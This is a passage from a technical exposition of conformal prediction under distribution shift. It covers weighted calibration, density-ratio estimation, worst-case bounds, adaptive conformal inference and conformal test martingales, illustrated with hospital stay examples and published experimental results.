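(Σᵢ w(Xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)².

With 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360, so the 1,000 patients determine the threshold about as precisely as 360 unweighted patients would. When a new patient is from group B, the infinite score has a weight of 5. The patient's 90% interval is then finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 45, which takes about 45 patients instead of the usual nine.

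Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a shift, they resampled the test data to make some values of two of the five input variables more common. The target coverage was 90%.

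| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True density ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Ratio estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Ratio estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights than without them. The smaller effective sample size explains this. Unweighted conformal prediction on unshifted data showed almost the same spread when the researchers reduced its calibration set to that size.

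### Estimating the ratio

Developers rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from unlabelled target inputs, as in importance-weighted recalibration. The guarantee then no longer holds exactly, because with a large calibration set the method has 90% coverage on the population that the estimated weights describe, which may not be the target. If a developer estimates group B's share at the second hospital as 40% when it is 50%, the threshold is 3.46 days and the actual coverage is 87.5%.

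The airfoil data were a favourable test because they had only five input variables and the researchers had built the shift so that logistic regression could represent the ratio exactly. The random forest sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of belonging to the target, which makes its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the forest's intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression.

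Ratios are harder to estimate for images. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, using 300 labelled source images and 300 unlabelled target images. Under the strongest corruption, the estimated weights raised coverage from 30% to 48%, short of the 90% target.

Outside knowledge can make the density ratio simpler to estimate. Suppose a patient's ancestry affects thousands of genetic measurements, and two hospitals differ only in their mix of ancestries. Among patients of the same ancestry, the measurements then have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the density ratio for the whole record equals the ratio for ancestry alone. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that a hospital could keep a sensitive yes-or-no attribute of each patient private and report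 only the share of patients who have it.

Weighting cannot make up for patients that the first hospital never sees. If only the second hospital treats children, a child's density ratio is infinite. All the weight falls on the infinite score, so the prediction set contains every possible length of stay. A developer who caps the ratio will get a finite interval for the child, but it is based entirely on data from adults. If the weights are right for the adults and children make up 5% of the target, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%.

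Calibration data are also much less useful when a group is present but rare. If group B made up 1% of the first hospital's patients and half of the second's, 1,000 calibration patients would give an effective sample size of only about 40.

Doubly robust methods reduce the dependence on the ratio by adding a model of the scores. Let M be 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, let m(x) be the true probability of a miss at input x, and let m̂(x) be the model's estimate of it. With p for the source, q for the target and ŵ for the estimated ratio, the estimated miss rate on the target is

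E_q[m̂(X)] + E_p[ŵ(X)(M − m̂(X))].

The model predicts the miss rate for the unlabelled target inputs, and the weighted source labels correct its errors. The average error of this estimate is

E_p[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(m(X) − m̂(X))],

which is zero if either the ratio or the model is right. Suppose the developer puts group B's share at 37% instead of 50%, and the model puts group B's miss rate at 15% instead of 20%. The true miss rate at a threshold of 3.85 days is 10.0%. The weights alone give 7.4%, the model alone gives 7.5%, and the combination gives 9.3%. Methods of this kind usually replace the exact guarantee with one that holds approximately in large samples.

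### Changed class frequencies

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). The method weights each calibration score by its class's frequency in the target population divided by that class's frequency in the source population. In the earlier appendicitis example, the weight is 1/3 for patients with appendicitis and 9/7 for everyone else. Since the new patient's class is unknown, the method tries each class in turn and gives the patient that class's weight. The guarantee requires the true class frequencies, which the developer normally has to estimate from unlabelled records.

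Using a separate threshold for each class avoids that step. A new patient with appendicitis is exchangeable with the appendicitis patients in the calibration set, no matter how common the disease has become. Coverage is then at least 90% within every class and therefore under every label shift. The sets can be larger, though, and a 90% set must include any class with fewer than nine calibration examples.

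### A bound for unknown shifts

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage a method can lose when nobody knows the form of the shift. They give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data, and the new case a weight of 1. Let w̃ᵢ be these weights divided by their total. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new one last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new case and case i have swapped places. The total variation distance d_TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The result is

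coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(S, Sⁱ).

The proof has five steps:

1. Call a position in the list "high" if its score exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of the whole list. In any list, the high positions have a total weight of at most α.
2. The prediction set misses the outcome only if the last position is high.
3. After the swap with case i, the new score is in position i and is still high, because the swap can only take weight away from it. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability that position i is high in Sⁱ.
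4. This differs by at most d_TV(S, Sⁱ) from the probability that position i is high in S.
5. Averaging over all positions with the weights w̃ᵢ gives at most α, by the first step, plus the weighted sum of distances.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the method keeps its full coverage. By contrast, errors in estimating density-ratio weights can reduce coverage even when there is no shift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) uses the same fixed weights to control losses other than miscoverage.

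The method suits data that drift over time, where a developer can trust recent cases more without knowing exactly what has changed. If the weights are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on into the past, and the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), which is two percentage points for ε = 0.0001. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. Weights that shrink faster reduce the influence of old data sooner but leave fewer examples to set the threshold. If every weight is zero, no coverage is lost, but only because the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

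Barber and colleagues used these weights to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states from prices and demand, with data from 1996 to 1999. They also ran each method on a shuffled copy of the data, which is exchangeable. The weighted regression in the table gives recent cases more influence on both the model and the threshold.

| Method | Coverage, original order | Width | Coverage, shuffled | Width |
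|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weighted threshold | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weighted threshold and regression | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

Ordinary conformal prediction lost most of its coverage in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier. The weighted regression gave narrower intervals than ordinary conformal prediction and covered more outcomes, because a model that follows the drift makes smaller errors.

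The bound can be far below the true coverage. With equal weights and a large calibration set from the first hospital, using the distance between complete patient records guarantees only 26% coverage at the second hospital. Using the distance between scores raises this to 55%, because differences that don't affect the errors don't change the scores. For a single shift like this one, Correia and Louizos give a simpler argument. Coverage is the probability of one event, so it can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two score distributions. That distance is 0.194 here, which guarantees about 71% coverage, almost exactly the true value.

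We can calculate these figures only because the example specifies both distributions. In practice, the distance between score distributions depends on target outcomes, which the developer doesn't have. Barber and colleagues describe the bound as useful mainly for choosing weights with rough prior knowledge, and they leave open whether anyone can tell from the data when the loss will be large. The loss is also additive, so five points matter little to a user who tolerates 20% misses, but they turn a 1% miss rate into 6%.

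### Planning for the worst case

A developer willing to assume a limit on the shift can enlarge the prediction sets in advance. If the total variation distance between source and target scores is at most δ, calibrating for coverage of 1 − α + δ on the source is enough to keep coverage of at least 1 − α on the target. But if δ exceeds α, as in the two-hospital example (δ = 0.194, α = 0.1), the calibration level is above 100%, so every prediction set must include all possible outcomes.

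Cauchois and colleagues (2020), whose work Barber and colleagues cite, instead limit the f-divergence between the two distributions. This family of measures includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the target of the logarithm of the density ratio. If the divergence is at most D, an event with source probability β has a target probability of at least a, where a is the smallest number for which

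a log(a/β) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − β)) ≤ D.

For the two hospitals, D is 0.51. To be sure of 90% coverage under every shift of this size, the developer needs 99.98% coverage on the source. The threshold is then 9.1 days instead of the 3.85 that the actual shift requires, and a finite interval requires about 4,300 calibration patients. The extra width protects against all other shifts of the same size, including concept shifts and shifts towards the patients for whom the model's predictions are worst. The developer cannot tell from the source data what D should be.

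A more specific limit is available for small adversarial changes to the input. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most a distance r without changing its true label, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The attack can then raise the true label's score by at most Lr, so adding Lr to the threshold preserves coverage. In the earlier example with 19 calibration patients, an attack that could shift the predicted stay by one day would require widening the interval from ±3.1 to ±4.1 days. If the developer leaves the threshold unchanged, coverage falls by at most CLr, where C is the highest density of the source scores. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) shows this for shifts that move every input by a limited distance.

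For large neural networks, provable values of L are often too high to be useful. Averaging the score over many noisy copies of the input avoids this problem. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, moving the input by r changes the average by at most about 0.4r/σ for any network. More noise lowers this bound but also blurs the differences between classes, which makes the prediction sets larger.

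### Learning from unlabelled target inputs

Unlabelled target inputs contain some information about coverage even without a density ratio. Correia and Louizos compare the distribution functions of the true label's score, F_P in the source and F_Q in the target. A threshold t chosen to give coverage F_P(t) gives F_Q(t) in the target. They average the difference over all coverage levels and call the result the total coverage gap.

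F_Q depends on the missing labels, but a classifier gives a score to every class. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these, so F_Q lies between two functions computable from unlabelled images. These functions put an upper limit on the gap, and the method searches for weights on the calibration examples that minimize this limit. The name optimal transport comes from a version of the limit that measures how far one score distribution must move to match another.

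A second variant uses the scores of a random class and a class drawn from the model's probabilities. These give tighter bounds, which usually contain F_Q but aren't guaranteed to. The table shows coverage, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. iWildCam contains photographs of wildlife from new camera locations.

| Method | ImageNet-C, mild | ImageNet-C, medium | ImageNet-C, severe | iWildCam |
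|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) | 79.6% (24.4) |
| Estimated density ratio | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) | 80.3% (25.8) |
| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 92.7% (17.8) | 89.4% (72.2) | 74.7% (151.4) | 85.2% (37.5) |
| Transport, random classes | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) | 88.2% (46.2) |
| Optimal threshold | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.9% (80.1) | 89.7% (338.6) | 90.0% (51.6) |

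The transport methods recovered most of the lost coverage, but their coverage was too high under mild corruption and too low under severe corruption. Under severe corruption, even the optimal threshold needed sets of 339 of the 1,000 classes, because the classifier no longer recognised the images and changing the threshold cannot fix that. A simpler method, which adjusts the threshold based on the spread of the predicted probabilities, reached 86.1% coverage under severe corruption. When the class frequencies also changed, its coverage fell to 31.2%, while the random-class variant stayed at 84.5%.

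None of this guarantees 90% coverage. The limit on the coverage gap may be loose, and the weights that minimise the limit may not minimise the gap. Correia and Louizos warn that the correction can make coverage less accurate when there is little or no shift, and they advise checking for a shift first.

Siahkali and colleagues calibrate on the target inputs, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. They assume that class frequencies stay the same and that the inputs within each class move only a limited distance. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ℓ − Lρ, where ℓ is a source loss that counts errors and correct predictions with small margins, L limits how fast the classifier's margin changes with the input, and ρ is the average distance moved.

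The predicted label always has the lowest score, so these pseudo-labels make the threshold too low. Apart from ties, each set contains one label or none, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. To correct this, the researchers replace the predicted label with a random one wherever the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, which they tune on labelled source data. They tested the method on images with a changed appearance and added noise, with a target coverage of 80%.

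| Data set and noise level | Source calibration | Predicted labels | Tuned random labels | Set size, tuned | Set size, true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 2.27 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 3.84 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 4.84 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 15.23 | 5.76 |

On CIFAR-100, plain pseudo-labels did far more harm than the mild shift itself. Siahkali and colleagues prove that the tuned version never has lower expected coverage than the plain one. However, tuning on the source can't ensure that coverage reaches 80%. The tuned version's coverage in the table ranges from 52.5% to 93.1%, and a user without target labels couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

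### Unknown mixtures and language models

The problem is easier if the target is a new mixture of subpopulations that are all present in the calibration data. Wang and colleagues train a classifier to predict which subpopulation an input comes from. They average its outputs over the unlabelled target inputs to estimate the share λ_k of each subpopulation k, and choose the smallest threshold t for which

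Σ_k λ_k · m_k(t)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Here n_k is the number of calibration examples from subpopulation k, and m_k(t) is how many of them have scores of at most t. For patient groups A and B, the estimated shares would be 50% each, and the threshold would again be about 3.85 days. The guarantee requires the estimated shares to be right on average for every target mixture that might occur. Another version computes the shares separately for each new input and needs a multicalibrated classifier, which is harder to train.

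This condition is harder to meet when subpopulations overlap. A classifier trained on the source mixture is then subject to label shift, with subpopulations in place of classes. Like the program that still gave a 72% chance of appendicitis at the second hospital, it will keep giving higher probabilities to the subpopulations that were common in training. This problem disappears if the inputs clearly identify each subpopulation.

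When nobody has recorded the subpopulations, Wang and colleagues weight calibration examples by how similar their embeddings are to the new input's, and drop the least similar. They support this version with experiments instead of a proof.

They also applied their methods to language models that answer short questions. A detector flags an answer as a likely hallucination, or false statement, when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the detector catches a chosen share of the false answers. The share caught varied widely between test sets with different mixtures of questions when the threshold was fixed, but stayed close to the target when the thresholds were adaptive. A detector can meet the target and still flag many correct answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of question missing from the calibration data.

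### Inputs that the model chooses

Some shifts come from using a model to choose new inputs. For example, a laboratory might train a model on measured proteins, use it to pick a promising new one, measure that protein and train again. The new input then depends on the calibration data, so a density ratio between two fixed distributions no longer describes the shift. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) solved this for a single round. Their weight for case i is proportional to the probability of selecting xᵢ using a model trained on the other n cases, divided by the probability of xᵢ under the initial sampling distribution.

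Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, removed the restriction to one round. If f is the joint density of the n + 1 cases in order, then

P(case i is last | the n + 1 cases) = Σ f(orders with i last) / Σ f(all orders).

This is the definition of conditional probability, and using these probabilities as weights gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Exchangeability and covariate shift are special cases in which most of f cancels. Without such cancellation, the calculation is infeasible, because even 19 calibration patients and one new patient can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Someone who knew all of f would also have little use for a conformal set, because f already determines the distribution of the next outcome given everything seen so far.

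The theorem becomes useful when the only part of f that depends on the order is known. In the protein example, the laboratory's software sets the selection probabilities, and the unknown distribution of the measurement given the protein cancels out of the weights. For 32 initial proteins and five rounds, the exact weights still require about 52 million products, so Prinster and colleagues keep only the selection probabilities from the last few rounds. Keeping two rounds reduces the number of products to 1,332, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

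In simulated protein design with linear models, this approximation kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method sometimes fell below it. With a neural network, using the last three or four rounds kept coverage on target for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how strongly the software could favour particular proteins made the intervals finite without losing coverage. The selection has to be partly random, because if the software always picked the protein with the highest prediction, the older cases would usually have no chance of being the new one, and all the weight would fall on the infinite score.

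### Where a Bayesian model enters

In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues used a Gaussian process to choose the next input, favouring those with high posterior variance. Their method kept its coverage over 70 rounds. The posterior variance may have been a poor guide to the real uncertainty, but that would not make the weights wrong, because they depend only on the probabilities with which the software selected each input. The same theory filled a gap in earlier work by Stanton and colleagues (2023), who combined conformal prediction with Bayesian optimisation but could prove coverage only for the first round.

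If the weights are right, the guarantee still holds whatever posterior is used as the nonconformity score. A good posterior also protects against wrong weights. As the two-group example showed, a correct posterior gives 90% coverage in both groups when the score is the probability content of the HPD set. Reweighting a large calibration set then leaves the threshold unchanged, even if the developer's estimate of group B's share is badly wrong.

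There is no such protection against errors in a Bayesian estimate of the density ratio, and averaging over the posterior doesn't make the sets more conservative. Suppose the developer has seen 20 unlabelled patients from the second hospital, ten of them from group B. With a uniform prior, the posterior for group B's share has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For any threshold, the miss rate is a linear function of this share, so its posterior average depends only on the share's posterior mean. The threshold is therefore 3.85 days, the same as if the share were known to be 50%. If the true share is 70%, coverage is 86%.

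A more careful developer could instead use an upper limit for group B's share of the second hospital's patients. The posterior gives a 95% probability that this share is at most about 67%, and planning for that mix raises the threshold to 4.3 days. The result combines a conformal guarantee for each possible share with a Bayesian probability for the share, so its reliability depends on the prior and on the assumption that the 20 patients are typical of future patients.

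## Adapting prediction sets as labels arrive

The developer in the last example had to guess group B's share because the 20 patients had no recorded outcomes. But a patient's length of stay becomes known at discharge, and the developer can then check whether the prediction interval contained it. If outcomes keep arriving, the developer can widen later intervals after a miss and narrow them after a hit, without modeling how the two hospitals differ.

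### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard method of this kind, known as ACI. The target miss rate α stays fixed, but the prediction set for case t uses a working level αₜ in its place. The threshold is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores. When the outcome arrives, errₜ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and the next working level is

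αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where the developer chooses the step size γ. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so nine hits offset one miss.

The table follows six patients at a new hospital, using the 19 calibration errors from the earlier split conformal example and a large step size, γ = 0.05.

| Patient | Working level | Threshold (days) | Actual error (days) | Result | Next level |
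|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 3.1 | 3.8 | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 4.5 | 2.0 | hit | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 4.5 | 1.1 | hit | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 4.5 | 5.2 | miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | infinite | 0.9 | hit | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.025 | infinite | 2.7 | hit | 0.030 |

With 19 scores, any level below 0.05 gives an infinite threshold, so the next finite interval comes with patient 11.

Adding up the updates over T cases, with α_end as the level after the last one, gives

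average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_end) / (γT).

For the six patients, both sides equal 0.233. The working level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every outcome, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and therefore

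|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This argument uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the prediction sets. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used for γ in their experiments, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000.

The same equation gives the number of extra misses needed to adapt to the second hospital's mix of patients. Only 2% of errors at the first hospital exceed the 3.85-day threshold needed at the second, so the working level has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. This takes 0.08/γ misses beyond the usual 10%, or 16 with γ = 0.005. With γ = 0.05 it takes fewer than two, but the intervals become erratic. One miss at a working level of 0.02 lowers the level to −0.025, and the next six patients get sets that contain every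 possible length of stay.

### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of individual stocks, measured by the squared daily return. They made each prediction with a standard financial model fitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. The score was the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility, and the target coverage was 90%. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days and compared ACI with a method that kept the working level at 0.1.

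With the fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% for long periods, most visibly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if each prediction set had missed independently with 10% probability. The paper highlights four of the 12 stocks because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but ACI did well on all 12. In a later test of the same kind on shares of the chip maker AMD, reported in *The Benefit of Being Bayesian in Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2024), ACI's overall coverage was 90.1%.

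ACI's coverage also depended on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the errors by the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more, because the typical error then rose and fell with the market. *AdaptNC* (2026) criticises threshold-updating methods for keeping the score function fixed.

In a second test, the researchers predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west to imitate the order in which results come in. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while ACI kept it near 90%.

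### A frequency, not a probability for the next case

ACI's bound applies to average coverage over all cases so far. A rule that uses neither a model nor past outcomes can also satisfy it. The rule reports every possible outcome for nine patients in a row, then the empty set for the tenth, and repeats. Coverage is exactly 90% after every tenth patient, whatever the data. But the first nine sets always contain the outcome and the tenth never does, so no individual patient has a 90% chance of coverage.

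ACI behaves much like this if the step size is large enough. With γ = 1, a miss at a level of 0.1 lowers the level to −0.8, and the next nine patients all get sets containing every outcome. But the bound on the average is 1.9/T, compared with 181/T for γ = 0.005. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the bound tightens as the step size grows because the method overshoots after each miss. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one.

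Gibbs and Candès also studied the coverage of single cases, under stronger assumptions. In their model, an unobserved state of the environment changes over time and determines the distribution of each case, while the score and its calibration quantiles stay fixed. Let Δ be the average change per case in the working level that would give exactly 90% coverage. Once the method has settled down, and if the quantiles fit well in every state, the mean squared gap between a case's miss probability and α is at most

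Δ(1 + γ)/γ + γ/2.

A small γ makes the first term large because the method lags behind the changes, and a large γ makes the second term large because the level fluctuates. The best choice is γ = √(2Δ). Even for Δ = 0.0001, this choice only limits the typical gap to about 12 percentage points. The real gap may be much smaller, but the theorem falls far short of guaranteeing 90% coverage for each patient.

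### Step sizes, windows and regret

The best step size depends on an unknown rate of change, so Gibbs and Candès adjusted it over time in a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Other researchers have tried to speed up the response to a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes the slowness of most existing methods to how they train or update, and proposes correcting earlier predictions as new data arrive.

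To exclude the everything-or-nothing rule, many of these papers also bound the regret, which compares the method's total loss with that of a good alternative. The usual loss for 90% coverage adds 0.1 for each day by which the threshold exceeds the score and 0.9 for each day by which it falls short. The fixed threshold with the lowest total loss is the 90% quantile of all the scores, which is known only in hindsight. A method with low regret does nearly as well as this threshold, so it can't keep alternating between enormous sets and empty ones.

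However, a single fixed threshold is a poor standard when the data change. Suppose all patients in the first half of a long period belong to group A, and all those in the second half to group B. The best fixed threshold is 3.85 days, which covers nearly everyone in the first half but only 80% in the second. A method could match it and still cover too few patients for half the period. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) therefore bounds regret within shorter windows as well. In its tests on real data, its algorithms kept coverage closer to the target within such windows than earlier methods did, and their sets were smaller.

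Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, measure the coverage gap of every case directly. Their regret is

Σₜ E |P(Yₜ ∈ Cₜ | past data) − (1 − α)|,

where Cₜ is the prediction set for case t. Gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. The everything-or-nothing rule has a gap of 0.1 for nine patients and 0.9 for the tenth, an average of 0.18 that never shrinks. Any method whose average gap does go to zero also has the right long-run coverage.

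Their algorithm for scores trained on separate data, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on, up to the next alarm:

1. Set the threshold to the 90% quantile of the scores from the previous round, and keep it for the whole round.
2. After each outcome, look at every stretch of cases that began within the round and ends now. For each stretch, compute the difference between the actual and expected number of hits, divided by the square root of the stretch's length.
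3. If any of these values is too large, conclude that the distribution has changed and start again with a round of three cases.

Checking every starting point catches changes that an average over the whole round would hide, such as too many misses followed by too few. With N abrupt changes among T cases, the average gap is at most of order √((N + 1)/T), apart from logarithmic factors. If the distribution of the scores instead drifts steadily by ε per case, the average gap doesn't vanish and is of order ε^(1/3) for long sequences. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that chooses thresholds from past scores can achieve better worst-case rates.

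The theorems behind these rates assume that the cases are independent. ACI's bound does not require this, and daily stock volatilities are strongly dependent. The constants in the proof are extremely conservative. If no alarm has occurred earlier, the seventh round starts at case 1,093 and lasts 2,187 cases. With the theorem's alarm threshold, the algorithm would not raise an alarm in that round even if it missed every outcome. The result is therefore better evidence about how fast coverage can improve than about which settings to use.

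### Adding a prior

Zhang and colleagues use a prior to stabilise the threshold. Before case t, they mix a prior distribution P₀ for the scores with the distribution of the scores seen so far:

Pₜ = λₜP₀ + (1 − λₜ) · (distribution of the past t − 1 scores), with λₜ = 1/√t.

The threshold is the 90% quantile of Pₜ. If the scores are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the mixture Pₜ is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. The prior then has the same weight as √t + 1 earlier cases, which is 11 cases at t = 100 and 101 at t = 10,000. Because this weight grows with t, the method is not a single Bayesian model with a fixed prior.

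The prior helps most when past scores are misleading. Suppose the scores alternate between 0 and 1 and the target coverage is 50%. The median of the past scores can jump from one extreme to the other with each new score, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of cases. Mixing in a uniform prior keeps the median near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that with this prior, regret grows only with the square root of the number of cases, for any sequence of bounded scores.

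All confidence levels also come from the same distribution, so a 90% set always contains the 80% set. Running an ACI-style method separately for each level can violate this, and did in a simulation. On the AMD data, the Bayesian method's coverage was 89.9% and its total loss was almost the same as ACI's. The prior therefore made the levels consistent but did not clearly improve coverage.

If the scores are independent with a fixed distribution, a bad prior can change coverage by at most about 1/(√t − 1). At t = 100, where λ is 0.1, a prior concentrated near zero lowers the threshold from the 90% quantile of past scores to the 88.9% quantile, while one concentrated on enormous scores raises it to about the largest past score. By t = 10,000, the change in coverage is at most about one percentage point.

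For arbitrary sequences, the regret bound contains the inverse of the prior's density between the threshold and the actual score, so the bound becomes useless if the prior gives almost no probability to scores that occur. In a variant for continual shift, old scores lose weight but the prior does not. If each score loses 1% of its weight per case, the prior's share of the total weight stays at about 9%, so the influence of a bad prior never fades.

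*Score-Based Diffusion Priors for Adaptive Conformal Inference under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, 2026) puts the prior into the nonconformity score instead. A diffusion model learns from data which directions lead towards more typical examples. Jiang's method, DiffConf, uses these directions to measure how unusual an outcome is and recalibrates the result as labels arrive. On real data, Jiang reports prediction sets 6–39% smaller than those of existing adaptive methods, with coverage within one percentage point of the target.

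ACI's bound holds for any score, so a bad prior that enters only through the score can't invalidate the long-run coverage. It can still make the sets much larger, or make coverage fluctuate as it did with the unscaled stock errors. Jiang also claims marginal coverage while the distribution evolves. Guaranteeing this for each case requires some limit on how the distribution evolves, because an abrupt change just before the next case doesn't show up in past labels.

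### Betting against exchangeability

Adapting the threshold keeps the long-run miss rate near its target, but it can hide a failing model because ever larger prediction sets will still contain the outcome. A hospital also needs to know when to retrain the model, and conformal test martingales provide an alarm by treating each new case as a bet.

The bet is on the same p-value as in full conformal prediction, which is low when the new case's score is unusually high. If all cases are exchangeable, each joins the comparison set after its turn and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bettor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each case by

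1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and depends only on earlier p-values. The average of this factor over a uniform p is 1, so the game is fair and the bettor can't expect to gain. Betting on small p-values means choosing ε = −1. If the next five p-values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.15, the factors are 1.45, 1.40, 1.20, 1.48 and 1.35, and the bettor's wealth rises to about 4.9.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches c in a fair game is at most 1/c. An alarm triggered at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off by mistake. If a hospital calibrated on many patients from the first hospital and then received the second hospital's mix, constant bets on small p-values would typically reach 100 after about 70 patients. No sequence of bets of this form can reach 100 in fewer than 12 patients.

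The false-alarm bound may not hold if the hospital compares every new case with the same fixed calibration set. By chance, the set's 90% threshold may be too low, so that 15% of new scores exceed it instead of 10%. Small p-values then keep appearing too often, and the bettor can profit without any shift. *Finite-Sample-Corrected Conformal Test Martingales for Wireless Link Adaptation* (2026) bounds this sampling error and subtracts the largest gain it could produce.

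### Harmless and harmful shifts

An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. If all new patients belong to group A, their errors are unusually small, so coverage rises to 94.6% and a martingale that bets on large p-values grows. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids such alarms by weighting the calibration scores with an estimated density ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction. The martingale then tests the more specific hypothesis that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct.

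Their system runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs and detects a change in the patient population. When its wealth passes a set level, the system starts estimating the density ratio and uses it to adjust the weights in the other martingale, which uses the labels. If only the input martingale reacts, the system has adapted to a mild covariate shift. If only the label martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept shift. If both react, the system reports a covariate shift too severe to correct. This diagnosis is uncertain because a mild covariate shift combined with a concept shift would look the same.

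One test used a US survey of medical spending, with a harmless change in the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test cases. In results averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one avoided them, narrowed the intervals and kept coverage at the target. In tests with brightened photographs, the weighted martingale stayed below its alarm level under mild and medium brightening and exceeded it under the strongest.

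They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift. The comparison methods monitor the rate of misses directly. In the first pair of columns, the methods are allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and in the second, they are allowed one false alarm in about 20,000 cases on average.

| Data | WATCH, 1% ever | Miss rate, 1% ever | WATCH, one in 20,000 | Miss rate, one in 20,000 |
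|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH has a large advantage only under the stricter requirement. A hospital that can tolerate an occasional false alarm could track misses instead and do nearly as well, at least on the first two data sets, although tracking misses takes much more computation.

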